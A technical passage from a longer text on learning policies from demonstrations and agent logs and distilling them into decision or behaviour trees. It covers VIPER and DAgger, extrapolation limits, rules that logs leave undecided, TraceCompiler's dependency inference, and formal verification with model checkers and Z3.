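The proof requires a learning method with a convex loss function, roughly one with a single valley. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama point out in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) that the loss of a decision tree is not convex, so no known method for trees meets this requirement. Their method, VIPER, uses CART as a heuristic to train a tree in every round and gives more weight to states where a wrong action has worse consequences.

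A fixed log cannot replace the expert in step 3, because it records the expert's actions only in states the expert reached, and DAgger needs them in states the copy reached. Builders who have only old recordings therefore can't get these labels. When an expert is available, they have to judge one situation after another without seeing the chosen action carried out.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

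For more than a decade, the square in the bound was a standard argument against learning from fixed recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it does not apply in general. They kept behaviour cloning but used the logarithmic loss, which penalises the copy by ln(1/*p*) whenever it gave probability *p* to the action that the expert took. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the result is

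*J*(π\*) − *J*(π̂) ≤ 8*R* · ln(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

*J* is the expected total reward, so higher is better. Π is the set of policies the software chooses from, |Π| is the number of policies in the set, *n* is the number of recordings and *R* is the range of the total reward for a run. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of steps does not appear in it.

The proof counts errors per run instead of errors per step. The copy and the expert behave identically until they first disagree, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. Each run with a disagreement loses at most *R*. Policies that go wrong somewhere in a run are also easy to detect from recordings. If a wrong tree would depart from the expert in one run out of ten, the chance that it matches 100 recordings from start to finish is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000, whether the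 runs last ten steps or a thousand. The older bound is still correct, but it starts from an error rate per step, and a rate of 1 per cent can mean an error in every run of 100 steps.

The possible loss is independent of the task's length, *T*, only if the same rules apply at every step and *R* does not grow with *T*. A static tree meets the first condition, and a single reward for a cleared table meets the second. If the robot can earn a reward at every step, *R* equals *T* and the possible loss grows in proportion to *T*. If the policy also has separate rules for each step, ln|Π| grows too, and the possible loss again grows with *T*². Learning is also slower if the expert sometimes acts at random, because the error then shrinks as 1/√*n*.

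Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on the result for every set of policies. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's loss did not increase with the length of the task.

The table-clearing robot has three yes-or-no features, which give eight possible situations, and three actions, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible policies. For δ = 0.05, the bound is about 100*R*/*n*, which guarantees nothing with twenty recordings and takes a thousand to limit the loss to a tenth of *R*.

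All this assumes that Π contains the expert's policy. The person who pressed the radio button twice and then carried the cup to another bin did not follow any of the 6,561 policies, because none of them can count button presses. Pruning can also make this assumption false if the smaller tree can no longer reproduce everything the expert did.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study learners that are too small to represent the expert's policy, which is common in distillation. Their algorithm queries the expert in states the learner reaches, and needs only a model that can represent the expert's value function, meaning the expected reward after each action if the expert acts from then on. They prove that no method can match this from fixed recordings under the same assumption, since the data needed grows with the number of states or the complexity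 of the expert's policies. In their experiments, the expert was a small neural network, and the algorithm's advantage was greatest when the learner's network was much smaller still. A readable tree distilled from a large network is in a similar position, although the experiments did not include trees. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a related result, which it describes as an information bottleneck for offline learners even in single-step tasks.

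Mistakes in the logs are a separate problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that noise replaces a fraction of the expert's actions, and they require the learner to do as well as the expert would without the noise. If that fraction is 5 per cent, only 0.6 per cent of 100-step recordings would contain no noise. They prove that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner can query the same noisy expert about the states it reaches itself, the number grows only polynomially. This result matters for agents' logs, though the mistakes in them may not follow this simple model of noise.

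When an action is a continuous quantity, such as a motor command, a copy will hardly ever match the expert's action exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The main result covers smooth policies without complicated randomness, so it is relevant to learned movements inside a tree's action nodes but does not directly cover a tree that jumps between a few fixed actions. Plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies such exploratory data, along with policies that commit to several actions at a time.

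### What a tree does outside its data

A decision tree divides the entire input space, including regions with no recordings, so every input reaches a leaf. The leaf gives the same answer however far the input is from the examples that produced that leaf.

Suppose that the table-clearing robot can weigh what it is holding. In six recordings, the person drops items of 100, 150 and 200 grams into the bin, and lowers items of 300, 350 and 400 grams into it carefully. One question separates the two groups perfectly, and a common rule puts the threshold halfway between them:

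```
Weight ≤ 250 g?
├── yes: DropInBin
└── no:  LowerIntoBin
```

If somebody leaves a 2,000-gram laptop on the table, the tree selects LowerIntoBin, even though the recorded item closest in weight was 1,600 grams lighter. All three recordings in that leaf have the same action, so software that reports the share of matching examples as its confidence would report 100 per cent, just as it would for a 350-gram item.

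Trees that predict a number behave the same way. If the person gripped the six items with forces of 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 newtons, the two leaves would store the averages, 5 and 9. The tree would then grip the laptop with 9 newtons, while a straight line through the recordings would give 42. The data support neither figure. The 9 newtons is within the range of forces that the person used, but it may be too little to hold a laptop. *Decision Trees*, a page in the manual of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, lists poor extrapolation as a disadvantage of the method for this reason. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (2022) describes the same behaviour in other tree models with constant leaves. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) adds that such predictions are often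 overconfident outside the training data, and replaces the constants with models whose uncertainty grows with distance from that data.

A behaviour tree can respond differently because it has a status for "none of this worked". The builders could limit each action to the weights that the recordings cover:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── Weight from 100 to 200 g?
│   └── DropInBin
└── Sequence
    ├── Weight from 300 to 400 g?
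    └── LowerIntoBin
```

For the laptop, both conditions fail, so both sequences fail and the root returns Failure without starting an action.

| Weight of the item | Distance to the nearest recorded weight | Decision tree | Behaviour tree with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 g | 0 g | DropInBin | DropInBin |
| 240 g | 40 g | DropInBin | Failure |
| 260 g | 40 g | LowerIntoBin | Failure |
| 2,000 g | 1,600 g | LowerIntoBin | Failure |

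The difference comes from the limits, which the builders have to add. If they convert the decision tree in the standard way, they get Fallback(Sequence(Weight ≤ 250 g?, DropInBin), LowerIntoBin), which lowers the laptop into the bin as before. The three rules that BT-Espresso derived for the robot likewise cover every combination of their features. But with the limits, the robot also refuses a 240-gram item that it could probably have handled either way.

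Failure at the root does not make the robot safe. The robot is still holding the laptop, and the next tick will produce the same result. Standing still may be harmless at a table but not in traffic, and under the quadratic bound it can add as much loss per step as a wrong action. The damage stops only if a person or another program takes over. The root also returns Failure when LowerIntoBin starts on a familiar item and the arm jams, so whoever takes over cannot tell from the status alone whether the situation was new.

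## Rules that the logs do not settle

A tree can choose badly even if the robot never drifts from the recorded states and no errors compound. Several rules may give the same action at every recorded moment but different actions for the next item on the table. The learning software has to pick one rule, and the recordings can't show whether it picked the right one.

### Sixteen rules for the same recordings

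Suppose that the table-clearing robot is holding an item over the open bin and can either drop it or put it back on the table. The designer has defined three yes-or-no features: whether the item is rubbish, whether it is a cup and whether the bin is full. Together they give 2³ = 8 possible states. The recordings come from a person clearing up after a party, when everything on the table was rubbish:

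| Rubbish? | Cup? | BinFull? | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | DropInBin |
| yes | no | no | DropInBin |
| yes | yes | yes | PutBack |
| yes | no | yes | PutBack |
| no | yes or no | yes or no | no recordings (four states) |

A rule can choose either action in each of the four missing states, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the recordings perfectly. Half of them drop a telephone into an empty bin. Only one of the 16 puts back everything that isn't rubbish.

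The number of rules that fit the logs grows quickly with the number of features. With *k* yes-or-no features, *a* actions and recordings of *m* different states, *a*^(2^*k* − *m*) rules remain. Ten features give 1,024 states. With two actions, recordings of 1,000 of those states would still leave 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million.

Decision-tree software chooses among these rules by adding a question only if it helps to separate the recorded actions. Information gain, an alternative to Gini impurity, measures this with the entropy *H* = −Σ*p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ has the same meaning as in the Gini formula. The gain is the entropy before the split minus the size-weighted average entropy of the groups after it. The four recorded rows contain two drops and two put-backs, so their entropy before any split is 1 bit.

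- BinFull? produces two groups with a single action each, for a gain of 1 bit.
- Cup? produces two groups that each contain one drop and one put-back, for a gain of 0.
- Rubbish? puts all four rows in the same group, so the entropy does not change and the gain is 0.

The questions Cup? and Rubbish? get the same score for different reasons. The person treated cups and other rubbish alike, which is some evidence that the difference does not matter. The recordings contain no evidence about things that aren't rubbish. But the software leaves out both questions, so the finished tree checks only whether the bin is full. More recordings of party rubbish would not change this.

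One recording of a different kind would. If the person picks up a telephone and puts it back while the bin has room, the same algorithm produces

```
BinFull?
├── yes: PutBack
└── no:  Rubbish?
         ├── yes: DropInBin
         └── no:  PutBack
```

This is the right rule, but eight rules still fit the five rows, and the software chose this one only because it is short. Finding it also required someone to think of putting a telephone on the table. If the designer had not defined Rubbish? as a feature, the telephone would have had the same feature values as an empty packet. The new recording would then have contradicted the old ones, and an algorithm that keeps the most frequent action in each leaf would have discarded it.

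The decision tree treats a fact that never varied as irrelevant, but the version of backward chaining worked through earlier makes the opposite error and treats it as necessary. The recordings are compatible with both treatments. Rubbish? was true before every recorded drop, so backward chaining makes it a precondition for dropping, and the robot will not throw the telephone away. Backward chaining would also require the lights to be on if the designer had listed that fact and nobody had cleared the table in the dark.

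### Why safe demonstrations say little about safety

People who demonstrate a task usually do it safely, so their recordings rarely show the same action being safe under one condition and dangerous under another. Even when a feature varies, its role can be unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations don't show whether the distance is unimportant or the person was too busy to control it.

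Merker and colleagues model the probability of a demonstrated path τ as

*P*(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β*ᵢ* θ*ᵢ* φ*ᵢ*(τ))

where φ*ᵢ*(τ) is the total value of feature *i* along the path, θ*ᵢ* is how much the person cares about that feature, and β*ᵢ* is how consistently the person attended to it while demonstrating. Only the product of β*ᵢ* and θ*ᵢ* affects the probability. A person who does not care about the laptop (θ*ᵢ* = 0) and one who cares a great deal but paid no attention to it (β*ᵢ* = 0) produce the same distribution of paths, so more demonstrations of this kind cannot distinguish them.

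To remedy this, Merker and colleagues look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, use a language model to estimate which of them are likely to matter to people, and request new demonstrations made with the chosen features in mind. They report that these requests recovered people's preferences better than random ones, in simulation and with a real robot arm. The method suits the laptop case better than the party rubbish case, because `Rubbish?` did not vary at all, and a test based on variation would probably classify it as a feature that the person had controlled carefully. Merker and colleagues do list features that stay constant during training among the causes of the problem.

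Safe recordings can reveal more if we also assume that the demonstrator was efficient. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) argues that if a person takes a detour, every shorter route must break some rule. It illustrates this with a 5 × 5 grid. Before any demonstration, each cell may be safe or forbidden, so there are 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sets of forbidden cells. Each cell that a demonstrator crosses halves this number.

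| Safe demonstrations | Possible sets, from the safe paths alone | Possible sets, if every shorter path breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last row has 256 sets because nobody crossed eight of the cells. The assumption about shorter paths leaves three of those sets. No further task on this grid can separate the three, because no shortcut goes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

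Chou and colleagues also prove that if a robot moves at most Δ*x* per step, their method can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within Δ*x* of the edge of the forbidden region. A forbidden shortcut shows only that at least one of its points is forbidden. The method can identify that point only if its neighbours on the path are known to be safe, and deep inside the region the neighbours are forbidden too.

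The inference requires demonstrators who come close to minimising a known quantity, such as path length. If their paths can be up to 10 per cent longer than necessary, they may pass over a slightly shorter path even though it was allowed. Agents' logs fit this requirement badly. An agent that opens the same manual page twice is not taking the shortest route, so we can't conclude that a step it left out was forbidden.

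Even with unlimited safe demonstrations, we can't tell whether an expert aims to avoid only failure itself or every state from which failure is inevitable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a skilled driver steering a car through a forest. The driver avoids both the trees and every combination of position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. A driver who tries only to avoid the trees will never enter such a state, because a crash would follow. A driver who tries to avoid all these states will also avoid the trees, because the states include the crash itself. Both aims therefore lead to the same best driving, so recordings of it can't be used to tell which aim the driver had.

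The difference matters when the vehicle changes. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop. A tree distilled from its recordings might contain the condition "less than 6.25 metres from an obstacle". The condition mentions only the obstacle, but its threshold also depends on the brakes. A heavier car that brakes half as hard needs 12.5 metres to stop from the same speed, so the same condition triggers too late. Qadri and colleagues therefore warn against transferring learned constraints to a system with different dynamics.

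### Order and dependency in agents' logs

Recordings can also suggest rules that do not exist. The robot software of Gustavsson and colleagues treated an order of steps as required if it happened to be the same in every demonstration. Logs of language-model agents have the same problem, since an agent that calls two tools in sequence may have needed the first result for the second call, or may have chosen the order arbitrarily. But these logs also contain the values (arguments) that the agent passed to each tool. If a payment request contains an access code that only the login could have returned, the login has to come first.

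*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a system built on this idea. The system groups the logs of similar tasks and turns each group into a fixed workflow, a graph of tool calls in which a language model makes only the decisions that the logs leave open. The compiler is also a language model, and it follows a written procedure. Although the workflow is not a behaviour tree, it raises the same question of what may be taken from a log and built into a fixed structure.

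TraceCompiler accepts that call *b* depends on an earlier call *a* only if an argument of *b* contains a value traceable to the output of *a* and the compiler can rule out every other origin of that value: the user's request, fixed background information, default settings and all other earlier calls. For each accepted dependency, it stores the value, the presumed source and the excluded alternatives so that a reviewer can check them. If another source remains plausible, it reports the dependency as "suspected" but does not impose an order on the two calls. Many logs record each call's arguments but not its output, so the compiler often has to infer the source from the arguments alone.

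It also has to decide which repetitions to keep. Counting calls does not help here, so it compares their arguments:

- If the arguments change slightly until a call succeeds, the earlier calls were failed attempts, and only the last one stays.
- If each call has a clearly different argument, such as a search for another song, the calls are separate pieces of work and can run in parallel.
- If only a page number goes up, the calls form a loop.

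El Yadouni and Li tested a simplified version of the dependency rule on T1, a collection of computer-generated travel dialogues whose plans are written as code and therefore reveal the true dependencies. The simplified version is an ordinary program with no language model. For each value, it rules out every earlier call that used the value itself and attributes the value to the most recent call left. Precision is the share of reported dependencies that are real, recall is the share of real ones that the method finds, and F1 combines the two. The test covered 15,775 dependencies:

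| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call depends on the one just before it | 0.584 | 0.908 | 0.711 |
| The same, but only for pairs that recur in at least 60% of similar dialogues | 0.617 | 0.842 | 0.712 |
| Compare arguments, choose the most recent possible source | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.936 |
| Compare arguments, choose a possible source at random | 0.403 | 0.440 | 0.420 |
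| Compare arguments, accept only if one possible source is left | 1.000 | 0.071 | 0.133 |

Methods that use only order do much worse, and about four in ten of their dependencies are false, though they are also given less information, without the arguments. The last two rows are less favourable to TraceCompiler's central idea. On average, 8.2 possible sources remained for each value, so ruling out alternatives had little effect, and most of the accuracy came from preferring the most recent source. A version that accepts a dependency only when a single source is left makes no mistakes but finds only 7 per cent of the dependencies. El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that the result supports the preference for recent sources and not the exclusion of alternatives. The full procedure, which uses a language model, got 248 of 250 dependencies right, but they ran it only once and did not record the model's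 version or publish the individual predictions.

### A money request and a playlist

El Yadouni and Li compiled two tasks from AppWorld, a simulator of nine everyday apps. In one, an agent requests money through the payment app Venmo. The three logged runs contain 34 calls, about half of which only looked up documentation. The compiled workflow needs 11 calls for all three if the user is already logged in.

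In two of the three runs, the agent searched the Venmo friends list for the recipient, and in the third it searched the phone's contacts. Nothing in the logs shows what determined the choice. TraceCompiler therefore left it to a language model at run time instead of adding a rule such as "try Venmo first".

El Yadouni and Li tested the workflow on cases it had not been built from by withholding one run at a time. The workflow could look for the recipient only in the places that the other two runs had used. The simulator then checked the outcome with seven tests.

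| Withheld run | Ways of finding the recipient in the other two runs | Result | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Venmo friends and phone contacts | request sent | 7 of 7 |
| 2 | Venmo friends only | stopped and escalated | 1 of 7 |
| 3 | Venmo friends and phone contacts | request sent | 7 of 7 |

The workflow passed 15 of 21 tests in total. In the second case, the recipient was not among the user's Venmo friends, and neither of the other runs had used the phone contacts. The workflow failed six tests but did not ask the wrong person for money.

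That caution came from El Yadouni and Li, not from the logs. They wrote the test program by hand and made it require an exact match for the recipient's name. A program that accepted the first search result could have sent the request to a stranger. They also wrote the rules that extract the name and amount from the request, and they transcribed the workflow into simulator calls themselves because they had no software to run it. They therefore say that the score of 15 out of 21 does not measure the compiler alone.

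El Yadouni and Li also had to withdraw an earlier claim that the workflow needed both search methods, which they had made because the runs used both. When they ran the workflow with one method at a time, the phone contacts were enough for all three cases. In their first correction, they wrongly reported that the Venmo search worked only for the first case. Their test program had left out the search term and page number, so it retrieved only the first page of an unfiltered list. With these restored, the Venmo search worked for the first and third cases. They conclude that logs record the path an agent took but don't show which other paths would have worked. Likewise, a branch in any tree built from logs shows that some run used it, but the task may not require it.

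TraceCompiler produced no workflow for the other task, in which an agent had to update a Spotify playlist using songs from a to-do list. The logs cover three runs with 106 calls in total, but they don't show whether the agent added the songs or removed them. The agent read the instructions for both in every run, and the exported logs record viewing, adding and removing under one action name and omit song and playlist identifiers. TraceCompiler's procedure forbids an executable workflow when an irreversible step is this uncertain. It also forbids leaving the decision to a language model at run time, on the grounds that the model would have even less evidence than the compiler.

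The agent took one of the two actions, and a log with the original action names would have shown which. Logging the details that distinguish actions can therefore prevent some uncertainty of this kind.

Both examples come from a collection of 56 recurring tasks, and El Yadouni and Li do not report how many of the other 54 their system would compile or decline. They also did not test the component that decides whether a new request matches a compiled workflow. An error there could start the wrong procedure, in this case one that ends with a request for money. Because a compiled workflow skips the documentation lookups, it may also keep making the same calls after an app changes what they do, whereas an agent that reads the documentation every time can adapt.

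### Learning which steps are essential

Correct runs can also be used to judge other runs. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) uses two to ten successful runs of an agent to work out which steps a correct run must contain. In the paper's example, an agent opens the code editor VS Code and searches for a piece of text. Some correct runs show a loading screen and others do not.

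The software represents each run as a chain of screenshots connected by actions. It uses image comparison and, in doubtful cases, a language model to find screenshots that show the same situation, then merges them so that the chains form one graph. A state counts as essential if it dominates a successful end state, meaning that every path from the start to that end state goes through it. In the example, the essential states include the main window, the search dialog and the results, but not the loading screen, because one run skipped it. A new run passes if it contains all the essential states in the right order, with any number of other states in between, and ends in the right place.

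Sharma and colleagues built such a model from 3 correct runs and applied it to 25 others, of which 11 were correct and 14 had failed. The model classified all 25 correctly, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were right in 82.2 per cent of cases. The model was less accurate at identifying the cause of a failure, correctly identifying 8 of 11 product bugs and 1 of 3 agent errors. The product bug was artificial, created by running the test on a machine without the extension being tested, which is probably easier to detect than a subtle fault.

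A valid but unfamiliar route passes if it only adds steps, but fails if it skips a state that happened to occur in all the training runs, even if it reaches the right result. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a run that goes straight from launching the editor to the search dialog, which their method rejects because the main window is missing. The main window appeared in all three recordings, but that doesn't establish whether the editor requires it.

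In *Validating agentic behavior when "correct" isn't deterministic*, a blog post about the same method, Mittal and Sharma (2026) mention a keyboard shortcut and a menu as two routes to the same outcome. The software can recognise them as alternatives only if both occur in the training runs. If 30 per cent of correct runs use the shortcut and the rest use the menu, the chance that three training runs all use the menu is 0.7³, or 34 per cent. The software would then probably treat the open menu as essential. With ten training runs, the chance falls to 3 per cent. But if only one correct run in ten takes a particular route, there is still a 35 per cent chance that ten training runs will miss it.

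Because the method allows extra steps, it also risks the opposite error, accepting a run that does something harmful. A run that deletes a file between opening the search dialog and showing the results would still pass, as long as the essential screens appear in order. The method learns only what a correct run must include, and correct runs contain little information about what a run must never do.

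Mittal and Sharma plan to recompute the essential states as the software validates new successful runs. This would not by itself correct a step wrongly marked as essential, because the software accepts only runs that contain every state marked as essential. The evidence that the menu is not essential would be in the rejected runs that used the shortcut, and a person would have to recognise that those runs were correct.

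## What can be proved about a fixed tree

The recordings may not be enough to determine which rule is right, but a fixed tree contains one particular rule, so engineers can work out what it does in situations that nobody recorded. They can read the tree to see which checks lead to which action. They can also test it by running it in simulation or on the robot, though this covers only the runs they try. Verification means proving that the tree meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must always or never do, in every state of a stated model. A tree doesn't have to be easy to read to be verified, and a program can verify one with 1,800 questions. Even a tree with a single question, which is easy to read, may still fail.

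### All eight states of the table-clearing tree

The table-clearing tree has three conditions, so there are eight combinations of true and false. Suppose the specification is "never run DropInBin while the lid is shut".

| AllInBin? | Holding? | BinOpen? | First action to receive the tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | PickItem |
| no | no | yes | PickItem |
| no | yes | no | OpenBin |
| no | yes | yes | DropInBin |
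| yes | no | no | none |
| yes | no | yes | none |
| yes | yes | no | none |
| yes | yes | yes | none |

DropInBin appears in one row, where the lid is open. The two short recordings used to build this tree cover only six of the eight states. The other two are those in which the robot is holding something while AllInBin? is true, as it would be if somebody handed it another cup at the end. The table includes these states because it is derived from the tree's structure rather than from the recordings.

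The table isn't yet a proof, because if OpenBin returns Success immediately, the same tick continues to DropInBin. DropInBin is the third child of a sequence, so it receives a tick only after Fallback(BinOpen?, OpenBin) has returned Success, which means that either BinOpen? or OpenBin succeeded. The specification therefore holds only if OpenBin never returns Success while the lid is shut. A programmer might have written OpenBin to return Success as soon as it has sent the radio command, in which case the tree would look the same but the robot could drop the cup on a shut lid. The proof also requires that BinOpen? is accurate and that the lid stays open between the check and the release.

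What the robot is holding plays no part in the argument. The proof is equally valid for a cup and for a telephone.

### Model checking

For larger trees, engineers use a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates behaviour trees for the model checker nuXmv. The engineer has to write down the specification, the tree, including what each leaf reads, changes and returns, and how the world may change between ticks. Where the engineer doesn't know what will happen, the model can list several possibilities, such as the bin's lid being open or shut after any tick, and nuXmv tries them all. It either confirms that the model meets the specification or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that violates it.

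The simplest specifications are invariants, which must be true in every reachable state. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what must happen over every run, and computation tree logic (CTL) can also describe what remains possible. Serbinowska and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drone on a 20 × 20 grid that may move north, south, east or west at each tick. In CTL, AF *goal* means that the drone eventually reaches the goal on every run, which is false because it could go back and forth between two squares for ever. AG EF *goal* means that the drone can still reach the goal from wherever it is, which is true.

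For the table-clearing robot, "DropInBin runs only when the lid is open" is an invariant. A robot that never moved would satisfy it, so engineers also need a progress specification, such as AF *AllInBin*, which requires every run to eventually reach a state where *AllInBin* holds. The progress specification fails in any model where grasps can keep failing forever.

The way the tool encodes a tree largely determines how big a tree it can check. An obvious encoding uses one step for each node that the tick visits, and it has to store the position of the tick and the status of the leaves. BehaVerify instead computes the result of a whole tick in one step. It stores only the variables at the start of the tick and any choices left open during it, and calculates the status of every node from these. Serbinowska and colleagues compared the two encodings on artificial trees of increasing size, with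 a limit of 300 seconds:

| Nodes | CTL, one step per tick | CTL, one step per node | LTL, one step per tick | LTL, one step per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s | 1.31 s | 35.49 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | over 300 s |
| 519 | 0.24 s | over 300 s | 13.62 s | over 300 s |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | over 300 s | 153.65 s | over 300 s |

These trees are easier to verify than their size suggests. The largest has only 8,200 possible states, because it uses little more than a single counter. The number of variables and their ranges affect the difficulty more than the number of nodes does. For a drone controller with more than 30 nodes, checking a single invariant, that the drone stays within its height limits, took 87 seconds. When the team rewrote the tree to keep its memory in variables instead of special nodes, the number of reachable states fell from about 7.5 million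 to about 95,000, and the same check took half a second.

The original version of that controller, from *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025), also had a fault. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt it as closely as their tool allowed and found that the drone does not always land when its battery is critical. If the battery is first low and then critical, a node with memory can return straight to the child that was already running and skip the battery check. Ingrand's verification tool could express the landing requirement, but the original specification did not include it.

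BehaVerify's proofs depend on assumptions about the leaves. Every node is assumed to return its status instantly, and the world to change only between ticks, so the model leaves out a lid that falls between the check and the release within one tick. In the tool's standard mode, each variable also needs a finite range, so positions have to be rounded to grid squares. Most importantly, nuXmv does not check the engineer's description of each action against the real action. If OpenBin is described as returning Success only when the lid is open, the proof succeeds even if the real OpenBin doesn't behave that way. Ingrand runs the robot from the same formal model that the model checker uses, so the deployed tree matches the verified one, though the real actions may still differ from their descriptions.

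A leaf can also contain a neural network. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. Each network takes four whole numbers as input, the coordinates of the drone and the goal, so there are only 10,000 possible inputs. BehaVerify ran the networks on all of them and stored the outputs in a table, which makes the proof exact for these networks. The amount of computation depends on the number of possible inputs and hardly at all on the size of the network, so this method does not extend to camera images, which have too many possible inputs.

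One network reproduced its training data perfectly and the other was 99.95 per cent accurate. nuXmv proved that neither ever steers the drone into an obstacle, but only the perfect network always brought it to the goal. With the other, the drone could get stuck on the way, because the network can repeat even a single wrong action for ever if that action leaves the drone in the same state.

### How VIPER builds trees for verification

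Many control problems have continuous states, such as the angle of a pole, so no table can list them all. A decision tree still has a limited number of leaves, each with one action, which makes proofs feasible. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to produce trees small enough for such proofs.

VIPER goes through the same rounds as DAgger, with a trained neural network (the oracle) as the expert and CART fitting a new tree each time, but it chooses the training examples differently. The oracle also supplies *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect if it takes over after action *a* in state *s*. Before each fit, the software samples a training set from all the examples collected so far, drawing each state with a probability proportional to *V*(*s*) − min*ₐ* *Q*(*s*, *a*). Here *V*(*s*) is the reward to expect if the oracle also chooses the action in *s*, so the difference is the reward lost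 by taking the worst action there.

Suppose the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. If the pole is nearly upright, the worst push might lower the expected reward from 100 to 99, which gives the state a weight of 1. If the pole is about to tip, the worst push might lower it from 100 to 20, for a weight of 80. The training set will then contain the tipping state about 80 times as often as the upright one, so CART is more likely to add a question that helps the tree choose the right push when the pole is tipping.

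Bastani and colleagues use an invented corridor to explain why counting disagreements with the oracle isn't enough. The best exit is a side door near the left end, and the oracle goes left and takes it. A policy that always goes left agrees with the oracle at every step except one, but it goes past the door and gets no reward. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches another exit with nearly as much reward as the side door.

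VIPER also has a better proven guarantee than DAgger for policies with a convex loss. The excess cost is at most *T*ε\_N plus a constant, without the factor *u*, because ε\_N now weights each error by its cost. Decision trees don't meet the convexity condition, so the evidence for them is experimental. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

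The time needed to check a tree depends on its size. Bastani and colleagues calculated the robustness of the Pong trees, meaning the largest ε such that changing every input by up to ε leaves the action the same. For each leaf with a different action, the software finds the smallest change that reaches it, and the smallest of these changes gives the robustness. This took under 3 seconds per state for the VIPER tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree. For a neural network trained on the same game, a specialised verification program took between 12 and 649 seconds in four states and timed out after an hour in a fifth state.

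Robustness is useful because engineers can calculate it without a model of the game, but a robust action can still be wrong. For example, the decision tree drops items of up to 250 grams into the bin and lowers heavier ones. Its robustness is only 10 grams for a 240-gram item but 1,750 grams for the 2,000-gram laptop, so it is most robust for the items furthest from any recording.

Proving that a tree never loses requires the exact rules of the game. Bastani and colleagues did not have these for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simpler version in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle at the bottom. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played this version perfectly in tests. The proof uses induction. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within a fixed number of steps, the same argument applies again, so the game never ends. The limit on steps depends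 on the ball having a minimum vertical speed, which is 1 unit per step. The screen is 20 units high, so the limit is 2 × 20 / 1 = 40 steps.

The rules of the game and the tree together form a set of linear inequalities. The solver Z3 searched for a starting position that would disprove the claim and found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original neural network did not lose from that position, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it lost from others.

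Two repairs worked. One added a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that part of the game. The other lengthened the paddle from 8 to 9 units, which changes the game rather than the tree. After either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and each check took less than 5 seconds.

The cart-pole proofs needed stronger assumptions. In one version of the task the cart moves to the right, and a tree with 3 nodes gets a perfect reward. Z3 proved that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics, which is accurate while the pole is almost upright. For a cart that stays in place, Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole returns to upright after a small disturbance. The tree they had distilled from a neural network got a perfect reward but was not stable, because the reward requires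 only that the pole doesn't fall. They distilled another tree from a controller based on a model of the physics and proved that it is stable if the cart and pole start very close to the target position. That proof also uses an approximation, a polynomial of degree 5.

VIPER can produce far larger trees than these, but Bastani and colleagues did not verify any of the larger ones. Their tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the neural network.

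### Ten steps and two hundred steps

A proof for ten steps may give little idea of what happens later. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) trained 21 new cart-pole trees with VIPER and tried to verify them for 200 steps, but none passed. For 20 of them, it also found starting positions from which the pole does fall or the cart does leave its track before step 200. The trees had size limits ranging from 2 to 128 leaves, with three trees at each limit, so at least two of the three smallest trees fail from some starting position, even though each has a single test that can be read at a glance.

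Ordinary testing would have missed some of these failures. One tree passes the ten-step proof and has a nearly perfect average reward, but it failed from 12 of 100 million starting positions. The chance of finding such a failure in 1,000 test runs is about 1 in 8,000.

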